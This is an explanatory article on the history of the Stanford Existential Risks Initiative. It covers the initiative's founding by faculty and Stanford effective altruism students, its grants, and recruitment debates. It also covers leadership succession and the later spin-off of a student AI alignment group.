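# Student leadership of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

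## What was SERI, and who was in charge of it?

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a program at Stanford University for teaching and research on dangers that could end human civilization. It began in May 2020 with two faculty members, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, as directors. Students ran most of its activities in the early years, including summer research projects, a conference and discussion groups. The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a Stanford research center, houses SERI. The initiative is still active, and the program in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller.

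An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilization's prospects. SERI's usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, uncontrolled artificial intelligence and extreme climate change. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Luby described the worst outcomes short of extinction as those in which humanity loses its science, its art and most of its literacy, with no hope of recovery. COVID-19, then a few months old, did not qualify as an existential risk. SERI's funders more often write "global catastrophic risk", a looser term that usually includes disasters from which civilization could recover.

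Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and to act on what it finds. Many of its members work on existential risk because they care a great deal about how the long-run future goes. Stanford EA, the movement's student group at Stanford, is separate from SERI. Stanford EA's president in spring 2020, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, finished a master's degree at Stanford that year and later joined SERI's staff.

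### From a course to an initiative

SERI grew around a class on preventing human extinction. Luby is a professor of medicine who specializes in infectious diseases. Edwards had spent thirty years studying climate change and, before that, the role of computers in nuclear war. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still living in Ann Arbor, when Luby emailed him to ask about teaching the course. The two had never met, but Edwards told The Stanford Daily that he immediately said yes.

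They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019, and about 100 students took it a year later. The course is an option in Thinking Matters, a requirement for first-year students. In a mid-2022 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Jeyapragasan said he believed the course had had the highest enrollment of any Thinking Matters class for at least two years.

The interest surprised Luby and, apparently, people outside the classroom. "Then someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan, reached out to us," Luby told the Daily. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which became SERI's main early funder, also contacted Luby. That conversation led to the idea of helping students build skills for work on catastrophic risks.

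Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* gives December 2019 as the date of a $250,000 grant to the university. Luby and Edwards planned to use the money to expand their work into student research and a speaker series, much like the program SERI announced five months later. This timing does not establish that the professors drew up the plan alone and students joined afterward. Luby mentioned an approach from effective altruists before mentioning one from the funder, but did not date either.

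Stanford launched SERI on 15 May 2020, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Besides the speaker series, SERI initially offered $7,500 stipends for undergraduate summer projects. Open Philanthropy was to fund 10 to 20 of them, for a total of $75,000 to $150,000, which the December grant could have covered. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal. Jeyapragasan, who had led some of the work on the summer program, told the Daily that SERI received scores of detailed applications and that climate change was the most popular subject. SERI also hoped to tie its offerings to a new concentration, Catastrophic Risks and Solutions, in the university's Science, Technology and Society major.

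### Who founded it?

The answer depends on whom one asks, and each of the available accounts has an obvious reason for its emphasis.

Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* credits only the professors with starting SERI. Written some time after April 2021, it says that SERI "grew out of a collaboration" between Luby and Edwards to teach their course, and it does not mention Stanford EA. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on giving, and it was recommending SERI to donors, who are more likely to give to two senior academics than to a group of undergraduates. The recommendation came with an appeal from CISAC for support so that "Paul and Steve" could go on building SERI. Founders Pledge also relied on Open Philanthropy's research into the program. Its account is good evidence that the course came first, which the Daily's interviews with both professors support, but poor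 evidence that students had no part in the founding, because Founders Pledge had little reason to look into that.

Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* instead credits the student group: "Kuhan and Stanford EA members founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative." The page is an undated appeal for new board members, and several of its alumni profiles are still blank templates headed "Alumni Name". The claim dates from well after the launch, since the same profile covers Jeyapragasan's later jobs. Taken literally, it is hard to reconcile with a grant that the university received in 2019 for plans by Luby and Edwards, but it does show how the student group remembers its own role.

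The Stanford Daily is the most credible source, because its reporter spoke to Luby, Edwards and Jeyapragasan within days of the launch and the paper later corrected the article. The article describes SERI as an alliance of the Science, Technology and Society program (which Edwards directed), CISAC, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community. Only the last of these was not an academic unit. The article calls Jeyapragasan a "student collaborator". On 22 May, two days after publication, the Daily changed two points about the founding. It clarified that Jeyapragasan had helped to design SERI with others and had not connected Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy's money, presumably because the first version had given a different impression.

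That correction is more informative than either of the other accounts. At least one student helped design the initiative, which is a bigger role than volunteering for someone else's program. But the student most often credited with founding SERI did not bring in the funding. SERI is best described as jointly founded. The professors had the course, the standing in the university and the grant, and people from Stanford EA helped turn these into a program for students. It is still unclear who first proposed an initiative. The closest thing to testimony is Luby's "maybe Kuhan", which was a guess about who had made contact.

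At least one funder saw the student group as part of what it was backing. In the *May 2021* grant report from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, Ozzie Gooen called SERI "a fairly easy bet" and pointed to the past success of the Stanford EA community.

### Titles and duties

Luby and Edwards held the top formal positions. Founders Pledge called them co-directors, and *Our People*, a staff list for another Stanford program, gives Edwards the same title. Jeyapragasan called them "Professor Directors" in the interview with 80,000 Hours and said they taught the course, handled high-level strategy and did other administrative work.

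Directing SERI was neither Luby's nor Edwards's main job. Luby had a medical professorship and other senior appointments at Stanford, and Edwards ran the Science, Technology and Society program. Edwards's position was less secure than the word "professor" suggests. According to Founders Pledge, Edwards was a senior research scholar at CISAC and an emeritus professor at the University of Michigan, but had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts paid for the work. Founders Pledge asked donors for $100,000 a year toward Edwards's salary and a similar sum for a postdoctoral fellow who would do research and teach one or two undergraduate courses.

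CISAC gave SERI an official home and told Founders Pledge what SERI needed. It is a center within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, which the Daily named as SERI's host in 2020. This kind of arrangement lets a small program hire people through the university. By mid-2022, Stanford employed Jeyapragasan full-time as SERI's Program Director, and SERI had recently run a hiring round for postdocs.

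The Long-Term Future Fund counted 12 undergraduate affiliates in the spring of 2021. A year later Jeyapragasan was still the only full-time employee and said that the rest were mostly student organizers, though more staff hires were likely soon. Broadly, professors set the direction and the organizers ran the programs, which had grown well beyond the handful of stipends of 2020. Jeyapragasan, the Program Director, had recently graduated and so was not a student leader in 2022.

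It is harder to tell how much the professors intervened. Jeyapragasan described SERI's original mandate, to promote education and research on existential risk at Stanford, as "pretty open-ended", and its work as still experimental two years on. Because the mandate was loose and both directors had other jobs, the organizers probably had a lot of room to decide what to run, though this is an inference. The description of how duties were split comes from the Program Director rather than from Luby or Edwards.

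The Daily wrote "student collaborator", the Long-Term Future Fund wrote "undergraduate student affiliates", and Jeyapragasan spoke of "student organisers". None of these accounts calls anyone a "student director", so that title is best avoided, though somebody at SERI may have used it informally or for a time.

### The grants, and who controlled them

Funders' records show about $3.2 million in grants for SERI and its programs. Nearly half came from a single two-year grant of $1.5 million, which Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* dates to January 2021. Good Ventures, a foundation, funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

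Two technology entrepreneurs, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, gave smaller sums through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), the fund warned that some recommended grants might fall through for logistical reasons, but the EA Forum entry lists the full $125,000 as received by June 2022. Longterm Wiki's database entry *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists a further $333,000 from Tallinn, but that figure is provisional because the wiki's editors have marked the entry "needs attention".

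The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity independent of Stanford. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, and it gives free services to university groups that work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy gave BERI two grants for SERI's summer research fellowship, a ten-week program in which students worked with mentors. The date of the first grant is uncertain because Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* gives May 2021, while Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* refers to earlier support in March.

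| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Stanford University | Student education, including research and a speaker series |
| Second half of 2020 | Jaan Tallinn, via the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $69,000 | Stanford University | General support |
| Second half of 2020 | Jed McCaleb, via the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $56,000 | Stanford University | General support |
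| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 | SERI | Student fellowships, research, career development, speakers, faculty support |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 | SERI, via BERI | General support |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, in Longterm Wiki | $333,000 (provisional) | BERI | Collaboration with SERI |
| March or May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | BERI | Stipends for the summer fellowship |
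| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | BERI | Summer fellowship |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | Up to $24,000 | SERI | Copies of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for conference attendees |
| Undated, after January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $630,000 | SERI | General support |

For the two large education grants, of $250,000 and $1.5 million, Open Philanthropy named Luby and Edwards, and no students, as the people who planned to use the funds. The professors and the university therefore formally controlled that money, though organizers may have had some say in how a program spent its share.

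The money that went through BERI, about $1 million including the provisional Tallinn grant, was outside Stanford's accounts. Universities restrict what they will pay for, and Gooen suspected that the most prestigious ones sometimes have the tightest rules. BERI exists partly to get around these restrictions. In explaining a later grant to BERI, Open Philanthropy described the charity's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". The $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund was for stipends, seed grants to graduate students, a spring conference, future courses and BERI's own costs.

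Students handled SERI's conferences and summer stipends, so student organizers may well have had more influence over the money BERI held than over Stanford's. The funders did not identify who at SERI approved the spending.

Open Philanthropy also had some authority, because it supplied about 85 percent of the total in the table. Both it and BERI wanted SERI to find a wider set of funders, which was part of the case for the Long-Term Future Fund's grant. Gooen worried that the fund might defer to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money, in which case a second funder would have added little independence.

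## How far were SERI and Stanford Effective Altruism the same team?

Largely the same students organized SERI and Stanford Effective Altruism between 2020 and 2022. Jeyapragasan wrote in 2021 that Stanford EA had started and run most of SERI's programming. Jeyapragasan also counted getting SERI started among Stanford EA's achievements, but added that this would have been impossible without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy.

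That account was advice to organizers at other universities, meant to persuade them that campus organizing is worthwhile, which was a reason to credit Stanford EA generously. But other evidence supports it. In 2021 Founders Pledge listed four reading groups at SERI without mentioning Stanford EA. Three of them appear to be the same ones that Jeyapragasan described as Stanford EA's work: one on *The Precipice*, one on existential risk and the social sciences, and one on biosecurity that Stanford shared with Cambridge. Jeyapragasan, writing as kuhanj, said in a late 2020 forum post that the biosecurity group came out of an online social between the two universities' effective altruism groups.

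There are also two accounts of how a speaker series on careers in US policy began. Jeyapragasan credited it to Stanford EA's board members in 2021, and a year later to discussions at SERI's conference. Both can be true if the board members were at the conference, which seems likely.

The two teams did not overlap completely. Jeyapragasan credited SERI's conference and internships to Stanford EA together with other SERI organizers, so some SERI organizers apparently came from outside the group, though it is unclear how many. Some of Stanford EA's projects also had little to do with existential risk. Its members organized a summer program for high-school students on critical thinking and effective altruism, and founded the Stanford Alt. Protein Project, which ran a class on alternatives to meat for nearly 100 people. SERI also went beyond a student club's work with the professors' course and,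 by 2022, the hiring of postdocs.

### Who paid for the work

Jeyapragasan's pay makes the two bodies harder to separate. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement's local groups, offered Community Building Grants for recruiting and supporting people who may work on the problems the movement cares about. From September 2019, eight months before SERI's launch, one of these grants paid Jeyapragasan to work 20 hours a week on Stanford EA. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that this seemed a far better use of time than the teaching assistantship planned for the master's degree.

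In practice Jeyapragasan spent about 40 hours a week on effective altruism, an estimate that includes learning, brainstorming and socializing as well as organizing. It doesn't separate time spent on Stanford EA from time spent on SERI. CEA's grant was still running in late 2020, after SERI's first summer, so it probably helped SERI too, if only by freeing one of its organizers from other paid work.

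Jeyapragasan later chose the full-time job at SERI after consulting experienced people in the movement, and was surprised that nearly all recommended full-time community building and were excited about SERI in particular. They, at least, saw a university post at SERI as a way to build the movement.

SERI also paid students to do research, while Stanford EA's introductory fellowship was an unpaid course of weekly readings and small-group discussions.

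### Summer research and a conference

SERI's first summer program, in 2020, was open only to Stanford students and planned for at most 20 projects. The Stanford Daily reported that funding every proposal would have cost millions of dollars, so SERI offered part-time projects and a speaker series to students who did not get a place.

A year later the program had 70 people, after SERI moved it online and opened it to applicants worldwide. The growth was partly luck, because the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research center on existential risk, could not run its own summer fellowship in 2021 and its researchers helped with SERI's instead. Jeyapragasan claimed that Stanford EA and other SERI organizers were running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and the long-term future that year, and acknowledged that Oxford's absence was part of the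 reason. A Stanford EA board member in their first year with the group did much of the work of running the program, alongside several other organizers.

It is not clear how much the 70 received. The $210,000 stipend grant that Good Ventures recorded would have covered only 28 people at the 2020 rate of $7,500 each. Either some participants got less than that or other money made up the difference. Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million grant, which also covered student fellowships, is an obvious possible source.

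The Stanford Existential Risks Conference, a virtual event on 17 and 18 April 2021, reached many more people. Jeyapragasan put attendance at over 1,000, from more than 50 countries. The conference had talks, workshops and a platform where attendees could message one another and arrange meetings. The organizers regularly brainstormed projects that nobody was running, and the idea for the conference came from those sessions.

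Student organizers and Jeyapragasan did nearly all the work on both the conference and the 2021 summer program. But Founders Pledge credited CISAC and Stanford for SERI's ability to attract people like Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who took part in the 2021 conference and are also on the 2026 program. A student club without faculty backing would probably have had a harder time getting them.

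### Going online

Stanford EA had started recruiting worldwide a year before the conference. When the pandemic began, it moved its spring introductory fellowship onto video calls and opened it to the public. The discussion course needed little more than a reading list and group leaders, and several members were willing to spend an extra hour or two leading sessions. Effective altruism groups at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus ran fellowships with Stanford EA. More than a dozen organizers from other countries completed the course, and kuhanj reported that a few of them planned to start their own.

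Outsiders also kept some of Stanford's activities going. More than half of the participants in the spring reading group on *The Precipice* were from elsewhere, and as attendance fell, there would have been too few Stanford students to continue without them. By late 2020, Stanford EA had about twice as much weekly programming and twice as many active organizers as before the pandemic. Jeyapragasan cautioned that other groups might not be able to replicate this growth, since most had no paid organizer and the pandemic had disrupted Stanford's key people less than many others.

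In one term, 300 people took the introductory fellowship. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that finding enough discussion leaders was "pretty chaotic". The online courses then outgrew the campus groups. Abele and a co-author, who had helped with the courses, traced the movement's regular Virtual Programs to Stanford EA's introductory fellowship and a more advanced one at Oxford. The first global rounds of these programs, which Stanford EA ran for CEA, reached over 500 people in total.

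SERI's global summer program and conference followed in 2021, with many of the same organizers. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that the conference was a big part of the inspiration for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). *Announcing ERA*, a notice about a later spin-off, dates CERI's founding to April 2021, the month of the conference. This is consistent with Jeyapragasan's account, but the dates are so close that the founders had probably started planning before the conference, and organizers at the two universities already knew each other.

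CERI divided its work similarly, with students running some projects alone and sharing others with full-time community builders. From 2023 a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), took over the summer fellowship, and CERI went back to being a student group. One reason for the new name was that people kept confusing CERI with SERI, BERI and two other initiatives whose acronyms also ended in "ERI".

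### Research program or route into the movement?

SERI and Stanford EA wanted different things from the students they attracted. SERI wanted research and education on existential risk. In its advice to summer applicants, it asked for a proposal of under 500 words with a research question, a method, an argument that the work would make a global catastrophe less likely, and the applicant's main doubts. A question about how climate change affects health in California was out of scope, while one about the worst possible outcomes of solar geoengineering was a good fit. The advice did not require applicants to support effective altruism.

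The results look like ordinary student research on unusual subjects. SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* includes a model of a bird flu outbreak that spreads between humans, work on balanced diets for a world with suddenly reduced sunlight, and a study of nationalism, the media and nuclear risk in India. A student could do any of these projects without having a view on how to do the most good.

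Stanford EA had the more personal aim of getting members to choose their careers by effective altruist reasoning. Jeyapragasan's working measure of success was how many members did this and were highly engaged with the movement. In 2021 Jeyapragasan counted about ten people who had gone from knowing little about effective altruism to being very dedicated to it, and believed all the core members were by then planning their careers mainly by effective altruist reasoning.

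SERI could still bring students into the movement. Its advice to applicants began with an article by 80,000 Hours, then recommended *The Precipice* and lists of project ideas from effective altruists, though SERI noted that one list was also relevant to people outside the movement. Conference organizers sent copies of *The Precipice* to attendees who wanted one and directed those interested in careers to 80,000 Hours. Jeyapragasan described the summer program as a way to turn an interest in existential risk into a realistic full-time career, with mentors and a community. By the time of *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022), the program was in person in Berkeley and also accepted field-building projects, which aim to bring more people into the field. A student who applied to spend a summer on climate research could easily come away with friends and contacts in effective altruism.

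The course is a much weaker example. First-year students took it to meet a university requirement, and neither professor was recruiting for the movement. In a 2023 Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, Luby found the arguments about AI persuasive but said that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards answered "Not happening" when asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, and still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI.

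Not everyone who went from Stanford EA into existential risk work started at SERI. Gabriel Mukobi was mainly concerned with animal welfare before joining Stanford EA during the pandemic. Mukobi came to take the danger from AI seriously through the club and helped organize a campus AI safety group in 2022. SERI sponsors a student AI safety group, apparently this one, but its support came after Mukobi's priorities had changed.

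SERI's summer program has since returned to campus, and SERI limited the 2025 fellowship to Stanford students. CISAC listed the 2026 fellowship as open to students from freshmen to master's level, with 164 active applications. SERI still builds community through discussion groups and social events, but it now recruits from only one university.

### Criticism of recruitment and group culture

In May 2022, *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) criticized the movement's recruiters, with whom Hawking shared many interests. It argued that student groups were driving away the people effective altruism most needed by trying to produce as many "highly engaged" members as possible. The argument relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Organizers can count committed members more easily than people who leave after one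 talk, who rarely explain why.

Hawking imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice disputes the assumptions in the first session, gets thanks but no real answer, and loses interest. Bob has been looking for a purpose and is quickly won over. An organizer with a target to meet will spend time on Bob, who may then become an organizer and recruit more people like himself. Hawking feared that over several years the movement would lose its best critics. The evidence was mostly anecdotes from Hawking and a few friends, and the theory is hard to test because it is difficult to find out why people leave. Hawking accepted that focusing on highly engaged people broadly made sense in AI safety, but doubted that it did in fields such as government, where a hundred sympathetic civil servants might be worth more than one convert.

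Much of the post fits Stanford EA, though it was not about Stanford specifically. Stanford EA's measure of success was almost exactly the one Hawking objected to. Hawking also disliked it when organizers introduced effective altruism from a prepared script or logged conversations in a contact database without asking. Stanford EA had published the script of its introductory talk for other groups to use, and in 2021 it was setting up a database for quarterly check-ins with members who had drifted away. Keeping in touch with former members is much milder than secretly taking notes on newcomers, and there is no sign that Stanford EA took such notes.

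A few weeks later, Jeyapragasan agreed with much of this, including that organizers should admit what they do not know and that people can usually tell when someone is giving them a sales pitch. But Jeyapragasan also defended presenting ideas persuasively, since people aren't swayed only by the quality of an argument, and sympathized with full-time students who had no time to study every objection. Jeyapragasan added that people can do good work on existential risk without accepting all of effective altruism. That is a fair point, and it favors programs like SERI's summer research over Stanford EA's own approach.

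Jeyapragasan, by contrast, regretted having tried early on to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact" that ran very big programs and did as much outreach as it could, at some cost to its most committed members. Hawking wanted groups to make more room for skeptics and the half-interested, whereas Jeyapragasan wished for more attention to people who were already deeply involved. Both thought growth had crowded out something valuable, but a group with limited time cannot easily follow both pieces of advice. The dispute has continued. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) criticized CEA for a "growth-centric" approach and worried that the movement had become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth.

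Building friendships was also part of how Stanford EA worked. Its members had a default time and place for lunch, active group chats and, in some cases, shared housing. Jeyapragasan recommended all of these to other groups in 2021, arguing that people do more for a group when the work lets them spend time with friends. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that he was uneasy about encouraging organizers to live together. He had done it himself and said it sometimes went well, but that it could also cause personal drama, blur the line between work and private life, and lead people to lose their friends outside the movement.

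Jeyapragasan answered that students normally live with friends and that the benefits tended to outweigh the drawbacks. Todd clarified that the concern was about living only with effective altruists while effective altruism was also a student's main activity outside class. The appeal to normal student life does not really answer that concern. The concern also matters for SERI because many of its organizers came from a close group of friends, and a student who cared about nuclear war but not about effective altruism would probably have found it harder to join them. Jeyapragasan did recognize the danger of cliques and suggested inviting newer people to meals.

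The Washington Post focused more on money, reporting that wealthy donors were recruiting students at elite universities to put rogue AI ahead of other threats, and that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent for this purpose. A new Open Philanthropy fellowship could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics wanted more attention to existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that those harms deserved a robust response too, and that the foundation had taken up the speculative risks partly because others were neglecting them.

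SERI doesn't fit the Post's description well. The large salaries came from a separate fellowship, and there is no evidence that SERI's organizers received them. SERI's students also worked on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. The Post reported that Open Philanthropy gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch SERI, but most of that money arrived eight months after the launch.

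Edwards worried more specifically about the movement's habit of publishing and reviewing research on its own online forums. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," Edwards told the Post. In its advice to summer applicants, SERI had recommended informal publications on two of those forums alongside academic sources.

The concern about recruitment is strongest where the two teams overlapped. Some people who ran SERI's paid summer program were also looking for committed members for Stanford EA, and a student who applied for the stipend might not have known that.

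## How did leadership pass from one cohort to the next?

The handover that made SERI possible took place at Stanford EA, before SERI existed. Until 2019 the student group had in effect one organizer, Jake McKinnon. It held occasional talks and weekly discussions that few people attended, and for a few years it gained no new committed members. McKinnon began to prioritize succession less than a year before graduating, and spent a lot of time with a few students who were curious but not yet very involved, including Jeyapragasan. They talked over dinner several times a week about effective altruism and what a bigger group could achieve.

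Jeyapragasan started running the group in mid-2019, and the part-time grant from CEA followed in September. Getting SERI started and finding five to ten highly dedicated organizers took up most of the first year. Much of the growth in programs came in the second year.

McKinnon nearly graduated without a successor, and later described waiting so long as the biggest regret of college. Jeyapragasan counted Stanford among the once successful groups that had died or nearly died. If no one had taken over, Luby and Edwards would still have had their course, but probably not a team of students ready to run programs.

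### The route from newcomer to board member

In 2021 Jeyapragasan set out a simplified version of how a newcomer became a leader, and admitted that the group was still working out the best way to do it:

1. A student takes the introductory fellowship. Organizers then point out the next step several times, by email and in one-on-one conversations.
2. Those who want more take an in-depth fellowship, start helping the organizers, or join a scheme for befriending more experienced members. They also come to social events.
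3. They join reading groups or an intensive career-planning program, and have many one-on-one conversations with experienced members.
4. They join the board, whose members run all of these programs and look for new projects.

Some students reached the board within a year of first getting involved. Board members led the discussions that new students started with, so a bad year for recruitment would have meant fewer discussion leaders the next year.

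Stanford EA ran its first introductory fellowship as a single weekly discussion for all 15 to 20 participants and catered every meeting. Only one participant became more involved afterward, and Jeyapragasan attributed this largely to a friendship with an organizer rather than to the fellowship. Jeyapragasan then switched to groups of two to five participants per organizer and found that three worked best. Attendance improved and more people did the reading. From then on, 5 to 10 Stanford participants regularly asked how to get more involved, and 1 to 3 became highly engaged organizers each quarter.

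Smaller groups may not explain all of the improvement, because the comparison includes only one round from before the change and organizers were adding other programs at the same time. But the explanation is plausible, since everyone in a group of three gets to know an organizer, which is what had won over the one recruit from the first round.

Small groups need more discussion leaders, though. Eighteen participants need one leader if they meet together, but six if they meet in groups of three. Stanford EA could not have run the small-group format in early 2019, when McKinnon was its only organizer. A reader of Jeyapragasan's advice also worried that one dropout would demoralize a group that small.

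### Recruits against graduates

Whether one to three new organizers a quarter is enough depends on how long they stay. If, for example, a core of ten, the top of Jeyapragasan's range, were spread evenly over a four-year degree, two or three would graduate each year. Stanford has three main teaching quarters, so the group would gain three to nine organizers a year. Three would barely replace the graduates, while nine would increase the core to 16 or 17 by the end of the first year.

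Four years is too high an estimate of how long organizers serve, because students don't start university as organizers. If they serve for two years on average, five leave each year. Within a year, the core shrinks to eight people at the low end of the yearly intake or grows to 14 at the high end. If nothing else changes, its size eventually settles at the yearly intake multiplied by the average years of service, which is between six and 18 people.

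The lengths of service here are assumptions, and the intake figure is Jeyapragasan's own, from a period when the group had a paid organizer. Still, by this arithmetic the group had little slack. A group at the low end could shrink for a year or two while still looking healthy.

### Advice on succession

Jeyapragasan advised other groups to find at least one or two highly engaged members who would reliably keep the group running if the current leader left, ideally for three years or more. In a four-year degree, that mostly means recruiting first-year students.

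A second rule, from the effective altruism group at Yale, was to avoid having a sole president who would leave the following year. A president who steps down a year before leaving is still around to advise the next one.

McKinnon's handover broke the Yale rule, but with only one organizer there was no alternative. McKinnon kept advising the group, which helped, and Jeyapragasan later thanked McKinnon for it. Stanford EA seems to have had co-presidents afterward. The forum profile of Mukobi, who was then starting the campus AI safety group, lists Mukobi as co-president of Stanford EA.

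Choosing the right successor is harder than choosing one early. An organizer at another university, who had drifted into leadership after agreeing to help with a fellowship, suggested picking people who really believe that running a group does a lot of good. Such people are probably less likely to quit. But a group that always promotes its most convinced members will have few skeptics among its leaders after several handovers, which is close to what Hawking feared.

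### A separate group for AI safety

In spring 2022, Stanford EA's organizers decided to split off a group called Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), focused on making AI systems act as people intend. Mukobi explained in *The Tree of Life* that dinners with AI speakers had attracted many students the organizers had never met, including some who knew about the introductory fellowship and had decided not to apply. Some members also felt that Stanford EA had become a group about AI with no room for other causes. A separate group could recruit the students who came to the dinners without driving away these members.

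Mukobi's website uses the word "founded," while the Anchorage Daily News reported that Mukobi helped organize the group. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the decision to split was collective and Mukobi then drew up a much more ambitious plan than the others had started with.

The plan was to create a new route into leadership outside effective altruism. Organizers would advertise in classes and on mailing lists, hold an introductory session with free food, and put those who signed up into reading groups. Students who finished and were still keen would become core members, with regular mentoring and weekly coworking sessions.

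Mukobi estimated that an organizer with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour one-on-one meetings and run one event. Four such organizers could support 64 readers and 20 core members. This plan required less organizer time per participant than Stanford EA's groups of three, but if people become organizers through personal contact with an existing one, it would probably have produced fewer new organizers per participant. Mukobi did not recommend the plan to newer communities that lacked both an established effective altruism group and four part-time organizers.

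Mukobi also hoped to make SAIA part of SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a research group, so that it could share their reputation and contacts. SERI's sponsorship, if SAIA was the group it supported, partly achieved this. By mid-2023 about 100 students had completed SAIA's discussions, the Anchorage Daily News reported, and its student-led seminar had counted for course credit. In June 2023 Mukobi called the first year quite successful but said it had diverged significantly from the plan, so the plan is better evidence of what the founders wanted than of how SAIA ran.

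The split may have made succession harder at Stanford EA. Mukobi was co-president of both groups at once, and any organizer who moved to SAIA left Stanford EA with one fewer. But SAIA could find leaders among students who would never have joined Stanford EA.

### Who ran SERI's events after 2021?

Students had done most of this work in 2021, but from 2022 the people whose work is visible are increasingly not Stanford students.

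Sage Bergerson posted the announcement of the 2022 summer fellowship, according to the EA Forum's list of posts about SERI. This shows that Bergerson was involved, but not that Bergerson held an official position. The announcement (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2022) refers to "our team" and gives no titles. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Sage Bergerson*, a page about a later research grant, mentions a paper Bergerson had written as a SERI fellow, but no organizing work or Stanford degree.

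The Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk* gives the clearest description of an organizer's work in this period. In it, a student at Trinity College Dublin recounts a summer as an assistant organizer of SERI's fellowship in Berkeley. The account is undated, but the mix of in-person and remote fellows matches the 2022 program. The student helped set up an office, planned online events with a community manager, and designed a three-day retreat for which the program flew its remote fellows to California. There were about 30 researchers. SERI's summer program still gave students real responsibility, but it no longer relied only on Stanford students.

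In 2023, a professional from a partner organization did at least part of the conference work that students had done two years earlier. Elizabeth Cooper, who announced the conference that February, had already been working for at least six years. Cooper's forum profile (elizabethcooper) lists the post of deputy director at BERI, the charity that held some of SERI's grant money, and describes the conference work as "supporting SERI".

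Academics were also more prominent. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* (2023) lists Luby and Edwards among the keynote speakers and directs questions to a "SERI conference team" without naming its members. Afterward, the two professors and the research scholars Trond Arne Undheim and Dan Zimmer discussed the results in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*. Undheim and Zimmer also wrote the introduction to the proceedings, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*. Students may well have been on the conference team, but it was academics who interpreted the event in public.

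By then, teaching was changing in a similar way. Edwards told the Washington Post that a postdoctoral fellow, rather than students and outside experts, would soon lead a class on alignment in the computer science department. The Anchorage Daily News quoted Edwards as saying that it "will be a regular Stanford class".

It is not publicly clear who organized the two most recent symposiums. The April 2025 notice, *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, named no organizer. CISAC's program for 3 April 2026 lists speakers for every session, with Luby representing SERI in the closing one, but doesn't list organizers either.

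Students' visible roles at the 2026 event were those of researchers and club members. The lunch break included a poster session and tables for student clubs. A forum notice, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, advertised a chance to see student research "for the first time", which probably means the first time at a symposium, since SERI had been publishing summaries of students' summer projects for years. Students may also have done less visible work, such as booking the rooms, inviting speakers or building the program.

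### Weak points

Stanford EA depended heavily on one paid person. Jeyapragasan estimated that a basic version of the job, with a good introductory fellowship and one-on-one meetings with promising members, would have taken 10 to 20 hours a week instead of about 40, which a committed volunteer could manage. But Jeyapragasan used the extra time to develop new programs and get other students excited about organizing, so a successor who did only the basics would have had less time to find the next one.

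SERI had a similar weakness in 2022, when Jeyapragasan was its only full-time employee. But it was better protected than the student group because its directors did not graduate and CISAC could hire scholars and staff. This may partly explain why SERI's events continued as the founding students left.

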